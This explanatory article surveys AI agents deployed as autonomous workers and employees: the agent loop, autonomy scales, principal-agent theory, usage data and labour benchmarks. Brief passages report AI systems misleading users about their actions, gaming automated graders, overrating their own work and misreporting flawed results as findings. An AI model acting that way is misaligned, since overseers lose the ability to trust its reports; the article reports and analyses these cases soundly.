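# AI agents as employees and autonomous assistants: delegating knowledge work to them

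## What makes an AI system a worker rather than an assistant

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and using tools, such as files, browsers and business software. Most agents on sale in 2026 run on a large language model, the same kind of program that chat assistants use. A person asks an assistant for something, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. An autonomous worker receives an outcome to deliver and decides the intermediate steps itself. Some organisations also give an agent a standing role, with set tasks, access to data and some authority to act, and call it an AI employee. The principal is the person or organisation that any of these systems acts for.

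All of these are already on the market or in offices. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, always-on agents that pursue a user's goals across different apps with little supervision, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*. *AI에 직급 주고 개발 문턱 낮춘다…'AI 네이티브 조직' 확산* (조, 2026) reported that the South Korean company Konan Technology gave an agent a company email account and the rank of *daeri*, a junior management grade. In a survey of 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026, *Putting AI on the Org Chart*). The managers came from an expert network and from two professions, so the figure is a poor guide to companies in general.

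You can't tell much about an agent's autonomy from its rank. Konan's agent manages schedules, books meeting rooms and files leave requests, while an agent with no title may rewrite software for hours without anyone watching. The difference between an assistant and a worker is easier to see after looking at the mechanism they share.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent adds a surrounding program, which engineers call a harness, that turns some of this text into actions. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, set out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's software agent:

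1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of what the agent may touch, and the person's request.
2. The model processes the prompt and produces either a final message or a request for a tool, for example a command that opens a file.
3. If the model has requested a tool, the harness runs it and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
4. The model runs again on the longer prompt. It may request another tool or try a different approach.
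5. The cycle ends when the model produces a message without a tool request, and control returns to the person.

In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram to be added to a project's README file. The model first requests a command that prints the file, and the harness runs it and returns the contents. After more of these cycles, the user gets a message that the diagram has been added. If the user replies that something is missing, a new round starts with the whole history attached.

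One round can include hundreds of tool calls. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter one. Late in a long task, the model therefore works from a condensed account of its earlier steps.

Anthropic documents the same cycle for its agent, Claude Code. In both products, the agent may change files or other systems along the way, so the final message is only part of the output. The basic loop ends when the model produces a closing message, and no separate step confirms that the work is complete or correct.

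A principal can add such a step. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a variant in which a second model checks whether a condition written by the user has been met, and sends the agent back to work until it has or the agent reaches a set number of attempts. Its example is a web page that must reach a performance score of 90 within five tries, but much office work has no comparable score.

### What the person hands over

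Assistants and autonomous workers can run on the same loop, so the difference lies in how much of the surrounding work the person keeps.

The user of an assistant breaks the job into steps and asks for them one at a time, whereas an autonomous worker plans the steps itself. Actual use often falls in between. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. People with more expertise in the subject got more work out of each instruction. These sessions were interactive, so they are weaker evidence about agents that run alone.

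An agent can also start work without the prompt that an assistant waits for. *Loop engineering* describes agents that start at a fixed interval, such as every hour to check a feedback channel for new bug reports, or in response to an event. OpenAI's Dots can start work without any request. Bonifacic (2026), in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, described one that noticed a forgotten invoice, prepared it, and sent it after the user approved.

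If an AI system can start work without a user, the user doesn't have to be present while it runs. A turn-based session pauses whenever the user stops typing, whereas a scheduled routine on a cloud computer continues until someone turns it off. Each task in the routine may still be short.

The harm a mistake can do depends more on what the agent can change in the outside world than on any of the factors above. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) separates reversible tasks, such as drafting an email or flagging a database entry, from irreversible ones, such as sending the email or deleting the database. A user can fix an assistant's bad draft in a few minutes, but if an agent has already sent the same text to a customer, the principal has to resolve the problem with that customer.

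An assistant's user reads each answer before it has any effect, whereas an autonomous worker's output may go first to a supplier, a client or another program, which may not know where the text came from. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agent products as of the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented default of telling users or third parties that they were dealing with an AI.

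### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea equipment. The levels of driving automation are a well-known later example. For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the role left to the user. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement.

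To make the five levels comparable, they ran the same request at each one, with the same model, tools and computer. The user wanted help understanding how generative AI had affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search queries, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code. | Full control of the workflow; the agent acts only on request or after approval. |
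| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The agent reads and summarises reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses data. | The user can change the agent's work or take it over at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the research. It asks the user which literature to explore further and whether the references are reliable. | The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over directly. |
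| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses sources, data and methods. It returns to the user for a login, an access key or confirmation of the report's format. | The user removes obstacles and approves consequential actions, including those named in advance. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report and works around obstacles by itself. | The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. |

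An assistant becomes an autonomous worker roughly between levels 2 and 3, where the agent takes over the planning. The change from level 3 to level 4 is subtler. A level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve or reject it.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. An agent's level of autonomy therefore doesn't measure how good or how dangerous it is. A very capable agent has a low level of autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that runs unsupervised all day has a high level even if its only tool is a calculator.

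Autonomy also depends more on how a product is configured than on the product itself. Staufer and colleagues placed chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. They placed business platforms at levels 1 to 2 while staff were setting up an agent, and at levels 3 to 5 once the agent was running and responding to events. ChatGPT Agent by itself covered levels 2 to 4. They warn that users of such a product may not anticipate which requests will lead to consequential actions, because harmless questions and real transactions go through the same window.

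Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a scale that looks similar and measures something else. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates each from 0 to 5:

- 0: AI adds nothing.
- 1: AI is occasionally convenient, for example for looking things up.
- 2: AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, and a human drives and reviews everything.
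- 3: AI does large chunks under close direction.
- 4: AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a human supervises, corrects the course and approves the output.
- 5: AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement.

Epoch AI's scale rates how far current systems automate a task, based on its staff's judgement, which they call quite subjective, while Feng's describes the role that a design leaves to the user. If a company requires sign-off at every step, its agent stays at a low level on Feng's scale, even where Epoch AI would rate the task at 4. The levels are also numbered differently, since mid-course correction is part of level 4 on Epoch AI's scale but level 3 on Feng's. Epoch AI's scale has a zero for work in which AI plays no part, while Feng's begins with an agent already in use.

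Competence and autonomy are harder to separate in practice than Feng and colleagues suggest. Their proposed test starts an agent on a task without help, adds user involvement until the agent reaches a chosen score, and assigns the autonomy level based on how much help it needed. A more competent agent would need less help and so be rated more autonomous, whatever its designer had intended.

### Delegation and the principal–agent problem

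Delegation means giving someone a task and the authority to carry it out while remaining answerable for the result. By this definition, letting an agent send replies is delegation, but asking an assistant to draft one is not. Tomašev and colleagues define delegation more broadly, as allocating a task and transferring authority, responsibility and accountability with it, because their framework allows both people and AI systems to delegate and receive tasks. Software, however, cannot be held accountable. Wiles and colleagues point out that a firm cannot discipline an AI system through the ordinary mechanisms of employment.

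In economics, a principal–agent problem can arise when one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) but has different aims and information that the principal lacks. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) distinguishes two forms of this information gap. Adverse selection occurs when the principal lacks information about the agent before the contract, as when an applicant exaggerates their experience. After the contract, the principal may be unable to see what the agent does, which creates moral hazard, as when a contractor bills for idle hours.

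In their classic 1976 paper, Jensen and Meckling divided the cost of a principal-agent relationship into the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on guarantees of good conduct, and the residual loss from decisions that still differ from what the principal would have wanted. Employers try to reduce these costs with bonuses, promotions, references and the threat of dismissal.

None of those incentives works on software, which has no wage to lose and no career to protect, but the rest of the problem remains. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue that even an agent with no interests of its own leaves a gap between what the principal specified and what the principal meant, a gap in information, and a residual loss. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026)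 reaches a similar conclusion from the economic theory. It argues that differing aims are neither necessary nor sufficient for the problem, because a badly informed agent can do the wrong thing even when its incentives match the principal's. *Multi-Agent Systems* treats unequal information as harmless if incentives agree fully and reports are truthful. The second condition is hard for software to meet, because an agent that has misread a purchase order will report a match that does not exist, even if it has no competing aim.

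An AI agent's aims can also still differ from its principal's. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that training can reward the wrong thing, so that a system scores well in ways its designers never wanted. More recently, Business Standard reported that OpenAI had shelved a more powerful model the day before it launched Dots. The company said the model had shown a high willingness to mislead users about its actions. A principal whose agent behaves this way faces moral hazard, whatever the cause.

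*Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) gives a precise version for shopping agents and makes no assumption that the agent has intentions. It defines "adversarial delegation" as the case in which an agent's recommendations vary systematically with the user's wealth:

E[p(r) | wealth high] > E[p(r) | wealth low]

Here p(r) is the price of the recommended item and E is its expected value. The user shared personal information to get better advice, and the agent steers the wealthier user to a more expensive product. The definition covers cases where the user has told the agent not to do this.

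Even if a firm cannot motivate its AI agent with a bonus, the vendor selling the agent still has ordinary commercial incentives. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) analyses agents that bill by computational effort when the buyer cannot observe how much effort the task received. In the paper's model, payment rises linearly with the result, and the agent's best choice of underlying language model changes at a threshold in the contract. The payment terms can therefore affect which language model does the work, which may give the firm something to negotiate with the vendor.

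### The same invoices, handled two ways

Wiles and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm whose finance department creates an AI employee for accounts payable and names it Heath Ledger. It has a job title, a job description, monthly performance reviews and a place on the team's workflow chart. Coworkers reach it through a shared inbox or a chat thread. The comparison below sets its duties beside those of a clerk who does the same job with an AI assistant.

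| Step | Clerk with an assistant | Heath Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The clerk opens the invoice and asks for help. | The arrival of the invoice starts the work. |
| Reading | The assistant lists the vendor, amount and due date; the clerk enters them. | The agent extracts the same details itself. |
| Matching | The clerk finds the purchase order and asks for a comparison. | The agent matches the invoice to the order in the firm's system. |
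| Discrepancies | The assistant drafts a query about a price or a missing order number; the clerk decides whether to send it. | The agent drafts a memo on the discrepancies and requests missing documents from the submitter. |
| Approval file | The clerk assembles it and forwards it. | The agent prepares a summary, links and a recommendation to approve, reject or hold, then routes the packet to the budget owner. |
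| Scheduling | The clerk puts the invoice into the next payment run. | For routine cases, the agent does this alone. |
| Payment | A manager releases the money. | A manager releases the money. |

Heath Ledger cannot release a payment without a human manager's sign-off. The firm has put the limit at the point where reversal becomes difficult. Someone can take a wrongly scheduled invoice out of the payment run, but recovering money from a supplier is harder. On Feng's scale, the manager is an approver, which is level 4.

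The last row of the table is the same in both columns, but the manager's position has changed. In the first arrangement, a clerk has already looked at the invoice. In the second, the manager may be the first person to examine it, working from a packet the agent prepared. Wiles and colleagues apply the economists Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. Formal authority is the right to approve, while real authority is effective control, which comes from initiative and information. The manager keeps formal authority, but how much real authority remains depends on whether the manager opens the invoice or only reads the summary.

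Authority can move even further, so that a person has to answer for a decision they had no power to make. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people who work with AI systems, including bankers who had to explain an automated system's loan decisions to customers. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

An AI employee is often the same technology as an agent that an individual operates, but it differs in having a formal role and the authority that comes with it. If the firm stopped calling its software Heath Ledger and giving it performance reviews, the software could process the invoices exactly as before, but it could not do the work without access to the purchase orders. The label may still affect the people around the agent, and Wiles and colleagues ran an experiment on how it changes managers' checking. The label does not make the agent an employee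 in law, since the software has no employment contract and cannot be sued over a wrong payment.

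## Which work people already hand to agents

In the usage records that AI companies publish, people use AI for software development more than for any other kind of work. These records are the most direct evidence of what people delegate because they capture the requests themselves, though each covers only one company's products. Surveys and company announcements cover more of the economy, but most measure who has an agent rather than how much the agent does.

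### Collaborative and delegated use

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on what people do with its Claude models. For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations from 5 to 12 February in two places. One was Claude.ai, the website where people chat with the model. The other was the API, the interface through which companies and developers call the model from their own software. Anthropic sorts each conversation into one of five types:

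- Directive: the person states a task and Claude completes it with little further input.
- Feedback loop: Claude does the task and the person sends back results or short corrections.
- Task iteration: the person and Claude refine a piece of work together.
- Validation: the person asks Claude to check work they have already done.
- Learning: the person asks for an explanation.

The Index counts the first two as automation and the other three as augmentation, which roughly means delegated and collaborative use.

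On Claude.ai, collaboration is slightly more common than automation. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* put the automated share at 45% of interactions in the Index's November 2025 data, and the collaborative share rose slightly by February. Automation is more common in programmatic use. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77% of business use through the API as automated, compared with about 50% of use on Claude.ai. Automation in the API data fell sharply between November and February, but API requests were still far more likely than chats to be directive.

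That fall could reflect how the Index labels coding work rather than companies taking work back from Claude. By February, Claude Code made up a large share of the sampled API traffic. It splits a coding job into smaller calls, which the Index labels as separate tasks, so one long delegated job can appear in the data as many short exchanges.

"Automated" is a wider category than delegation to an agent. The June 2026 edition gives "translate this document" as an example of a directive request, but someone who asks for a translation in a chat window is still using Claude as an assistant.

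In the June edition, Anthropic also scored how much Claude decided for itself, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme), which comes closer to distinguishing an assistant from an autonomous worker. Translations and calculations scored lowest, since the request largely fixes the answer. Apps, games and presentations, which involve many choices, scored highest. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. The average gap was 0.37 points, and about two thirds of it arose because people delegated more of a given task.

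The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Anthropic still found a gap when it compared sessions that ran on the same model. This fits Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy comes more from a product's design than from the model's ability, though some people may open Claude Code because they already intend to hand over the whole job.

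In the March data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to refine work jointly with Claude, and less likely to hand it over with a directive request. Anthropic had earlier suggested that experienced users delegate more.

### Software development

Tasks from computing and mathematical occupations made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026. That share had fallen by 18% since August 2025, while the same tasks' share of API traffic had risen by 14%, as coding moved from the chat window to tools such as Claude Code. Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic.

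A coding agent can write, test and correct a program alone, while people decide what to build and whether to accept the result. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on 66 interviews at 58 American companies, all Anthropic customers. According to a summary in the business magazine Inc. Russia, the companies said that agents let engineers write code much faster, but people still had to review changes, agree on new features and make management decisions.

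Some of this software takes over other office work. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* reported on 100 internal tools that interviewees had built with AI and described in detail. Of these, 80 automated tasks that people used to do by hand, and 20 replaced programs that the company had bought. Such a tool may do its task without calling an AI model, so usage records would include the agent's work writing the tool but not the work the tool does afterwards.

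### AI research

The most precise figures come from AI companies' own research departments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents succeed without help on tasks that the company's researchers give them. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

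Success depends heavily on the kind of task. The table below combines three of OpenAI's rates with two that *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reported from the same study.

| Research task | Share that agents completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
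| Building environments in which to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

Monitoring a training run means repeatedly checking for familiar signs that a model's training has gone wrong, whereas code that serves models has to fit into a large existing system. This may explain part of the difference. OpenAI also grouped tasks into broader categories for August to October. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* listed success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

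An agent's success rate depends on whether it includes tasks that needed human help. An earlier OpenAI report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), used an AI classifier to judge each task's outcome and excluded uncertain cases. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention, so the success rate for tasks of that length would have been more than twice as high if it counted every success rather than only unaided ones.

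Part of the rise since March may also be due to researchers' choices. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learn which jobs agents can't finish and keep those for themselves, the success rate goes up even if the agents stay the same. The rate understates how much the agents have improved if researchers delegate harder tasks instead.

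People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. High-level planning made up very little of what agents produced in the September data. Researchers credited people with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. People also have to correct finished work, because a task that an agent reports as complete can contain substantial mistakes.

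In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported a figure of under 1% for February, while Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* reported 1% for March. "Led" means level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, at which a human still supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached at least level 3, and none had reached level 5.

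Anthropic examined internal records, such as Slack messages, to produce the estimate. The company acknowledged that labs have no standard method for making such estimates and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

The 46% and the 26% are not comparable. OpenAI's figure is a success rate on tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to delegate, while Anthropic's is a share of all the research and development work it measured. Agents could have a high success rate on the tasks a laboratory delegates even if it delegates very little of its work.

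OpenAI and Anthropic are both reporting on products they sell, and their staff are unusually heavy users. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. Agents there logged six hours for every hour that employees worked (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*). An ordinary company that delegates the same tasks has a smaller budget and fewer people who know how the agents work.

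### Customer service

Companies commonly use Claude for customer service through the API, where their software passes the customer's message to the model. Anthropic gives the example of automated support for payment and billing problems. The customer may receive a reply before any employee has read it, and a person steps in only if the system transfers the case or the customer asks for someone.

Agents do some work that nobody was doing before. One dental practice in *Working with AI* has an agent answer late-night calls that used to go to voicemail.

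The best-known case of an agent taking over work from people is the AI assistant at Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In February 2024, Klarna announced that the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two thirds of its customer service chats. By Klarna's own estimate, this equaled the work of 700 full-time staff. The assistant may have done less than two thirds of the work if the chats left to people were harder.

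In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting people for customer service again so that customers could always reach a person, but it also kept the AI assistant.

### Finance and back-office processing

Two groups of business tasks, sales and trading, at least doubled their share of Claude's API traffic between November 2025 and February 2026. In sales, Claude researches potential business customers, adds details to customer records and drafts cold emails. In trading, it monitors markets or a firm's positions, proposes specific investments and keeps traders informed. These descriptions suggest that a trader often makes the final decision, but API requests alone can't confirm who placed the order.

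BNY, an American bank, has gone further in treating AI agents as staff. In 2025 it described "digital employees" that have their own company logins and report to human managers. Some validate payment instructions, and others look for and repair weaknesses in the bank's code. Each has a narrow job and access to the systems it needs to do that job.

The human part of back-office work can be hard to reduce. One company in *Working with AI* expected automation to let it hire 90% fewer claims processors than planned. But its employees still spent more than ten minutes checking some claims after the agent had done its part, instead of the expected two. The extra checking was worthwhile only if it caught enough errors. At another company, managers abandoned an agent already in use because staff resisted it.

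Companies have replaced contractors more readily. Nine of the 58 companies had cut back on outside workers, including developers, customer service staff, lawyers and administrators, according to Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026). One financial company let go well over a hundred data processors and developers abroad. Anthropic's economists point out that such tasks are easy to describe precisely and pass to someone else. A company that hires an outside firm to review contracts must already have written down what a review involves, and it can give an agent much the same description.

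### Research and writing

When people use Claude's chat and Cowork products for work, the most common results are documents and reports, at 20% of work conversations. Explanations follow at 9%, then analyses and summaries at 6%. People usually stay involved throughout their work in chat and Cowork, as the 13 rounds behind a typical blog post suggest, although an agent can find the material and write a full draft by itself.

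Users stay involved in well-paid work too. Anthropic matched work conversations to the occupations that normally perform each task. In conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations, Claude produced 1.34 times as much text per turn as in the worst-paid third, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. This suggests that people aren't simply handing over their most valuable work, since that should take fewer turns.

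Anthropic also surveyed Claude users and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to their usage. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often named work that needs judgement and an understanding of the particular situation. People with at least 15 years of experience were especially likely to mention trust and managing people. Roughly 30% of the respondents worked in computing or mathematical jobs, which make up 4% of American employment, so the answers may not represent office workers in general.

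### Email, calendars and purchases

Most help with email leaves the user in charge. Email drafts make up 7% of work conversations in chat and Cowork, and the user still has to send them.

Inc. Russia reports that non-technical employees at Anthropic have personal agents that run in the background, watching their email and calendars, compiling to-do lists from messages and preparing notes on the purpose of upcoming meetings. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* adds scheduling and reviewing purchase requests to the list, and says that administrative staff are moving towards coordination and strategic support. OpenAI's Dots do similar work for individuals.

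There is less evidence that people let agents buy things for them. In Anthropic's June data, 22% of personal conversations ended in a recommendation, which leaves the purchase to the user. The data cover only chat and Cowork, so they are weak evidence about products designed for shopping.

### Why deployment figures say little about work done

Anthropic's usage data puts collaborative use slightly ahead in chat, but company surveys can make agents seem to be everywhere. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* finds that more than half of businesses are deploying agents for multi-step work and 86% are deploying coding agents for production code (software in live use). A company can truthfully say it is deploying agents whether one team is testing a single agent or agents handle every invoice it receives.

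Surveys of the wider population give much lower figures. A quarter of American businesses use AI of any kind, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). Both surveys include people who only ask a chatbot questions, so the share using agents must be even smaller.

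The Census and Gallup figures differ partly because the Census Bureau counts businesses and Gallup counts people. Most businesses are small, and a shop with five employees counts as much in the Census figure as a bank with 50,000. An employee may also use a chatbot that the employer never bought.

Counting agents doesn't measure how much work a company delegates to them. In January 2026 the consulting firm McKinsey said it had 25,000 AI agents alongside about 40,000 people. Anthropic's figure of 30,000 is close to that, but it covers agents running at the same moment, while McKinsey's is a headcount. Employees work roughly known hours, but an agent may run all day or once a month. A company can also increase its count without delegating any more work by splitting one agent into five specialised ones.

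Even an agent in regular use may achieve little. Anthropic's economists examined close to 300 uses of AI at the 58 companies. In 55% of them, the company got more work done or did it better, but 19% had brought no clear benefit so far. Other steps in the process held back the gains in 6% of cases, checking the output used up the time saved in 5%, and the effect was uncertain in 8%. These results come from interviews with Anthropic's own customers, and few are based on financial records.

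The same interviews suggest that agents mostly take over tasks and seldom whole jobs. Only two of the 58 companies said AI had eliminated a role entirely and led to someone losing their job. About two thirds said they were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI, and ten had hired additional staff because of AI, mainly to introduce and support it.

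## How to tell whether an agent can do a given job

Researchers measure how well agents do a job with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed method of scoring, because records of the work people give to agents rarely show whether it was done well. In November 2026, the best agent equalled or beat a paid professional on 41% of the freelance projects in one benchmark, while the best agent in another passed only 12% of its assignments. These results are compatible because the benchmarks give agents different material and define a pass differently. No published score covers a particular firm's invoices or contracts, so anyone delegating such work usually needs to run a small trial as well.

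### Freelance projects judged against a professional's work

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes from the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation that warns about the risks of AI, and the data company Scale AI. Scale AI says the test uses freelance work because each project is self-contained, with a clear brief, a price and a deliverable. To build the test, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) recruited 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork, bought samples of their past work and added some projects from elsewhere. They kept 240 projects after several rounds of review.

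Each project consists of the client's brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The work includes 3D modeling, architectural drawing, audio editing and data analysis.

An agent receives the brief and the files and has to deliver without asking the client anything. Evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and choose one of three verdicts:

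1. A reasonable client would not accept the agent's work, because it meets the brief less well or is of much lower quality.
2. The agent's work meets the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The agent's work is acceptable and better overall than the professional's.

Three people judge each project, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work gets the second or third verdict. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. Agreement was easy to reach in 2025 because nearly every deliverable failed. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

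The best automation rate was 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had raised it to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some reports from that month give the model's rate as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that this figure came from a first count of only 218 projects, because the US government had restricted access to the model before the test was complete. On the 10 November leaderboard, reported in Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 led with 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%.

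Reporting those scores with decimals overstates their precision. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no confidence interval for the automation rate. If the 240 projects were a random sample of such work, a score of 41.3% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 48%. Second and third place differ by only one project.

The agents also had more resources in 2026. The original tests allowed $30 of computing per project. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. It also added a second agent that reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would and had the first agent revise it. The team found that agents tend to overrate their own work and that the review improved results. Some of the rise therefore comes from the setup, and the same model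 in an ordinary chat window would probably do worse.

Agents do best on sound effects, logos, reports and collecting data, according to Welingelichte Kringen. They struggle most with projects whose files must be consistent, such as a 3D model of a house that has to be right from every side. RLI covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out work that involves talking to the client, working in a team or waiting months for a result. So an agent that scores 41% on RLI can't necessarily do 41% of all remote work.

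The number of hours a job takes a person is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it, at least across different kinds of work. On coding tasks inside OpenAI, agents succeeded less often as the tasks got longer, but on RLI, success did not fall as projects took professionals more time. The Center for AI Safety gives transcribing music as an example of work that is quick for a skilled person but still beyond the agents, while they finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

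Outsiders can inspect only ten of the projects. The makers keep the other 230 private so that AI developers can't train on them. Epoch AI's benchmark review *Remote Labor Index* rates the test "Not enough info".

### Why people still do the grading

Human grading is slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use an AI model as the judge. The Center for AI Safety built one for RLI. Its judge was an agent that opened both deliverables, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The team adjusted the judge until its verdicts on four earlier models matched the human pass rate of 3.3%. They then applied it to two newer models:

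| Model | Pass rate from human evaluators | Pass rate from the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge overestimated GPT-5.5 by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8 by a factor of 2.3. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human evaluators did. Such a judge can help someone choose between two agents, but it can't show that the better one is good enough for the job.

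One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests how the error arises. The client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the model in the right program and inspect its geometry. Operating such programs is among the things current agents do worst, so the judge has the same weakness as the agent it grades.

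Newer models may also be better at satisfying an automated judge than a client. The commentator thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not match what the user wanted. This is one person's impression, but it would explain why a judge that works on old models makes mistakes on new ones.

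### One organisation's own tasks

In February, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tested agents on several tasks from his own job. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, he judged the work by whether it was good enough that he would want to use it in practice. The agents failed every task. One task was to move an article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and newsletter. The agent transferred some of the text to the newsletter and had trouble with the footnotes.

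By October, Epoch AI had turned this into a larger test. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* how Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Staff scored the results with rubrics that listed the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Every output would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

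One of the tasks was to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, which included setting a token budget, a limit on how much text a model may produce. GPT-6 Astra set the limit too low, and 22% of the runs ended without any answer. It treated these blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. A careful researcher would have raised the limit and run the experiment again.

This mistake is hard to see in the finished work. The write-up has an experiment, a result and an explanation, and a manager would have to look at the individual runs to learn that the result came from a bad setting. Correcting it means repeating the experiment, so an output can meet most of its requirements and still save little work.

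Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even when given many examples of Epoch AI's graphics, while a staff designer made a simple one.

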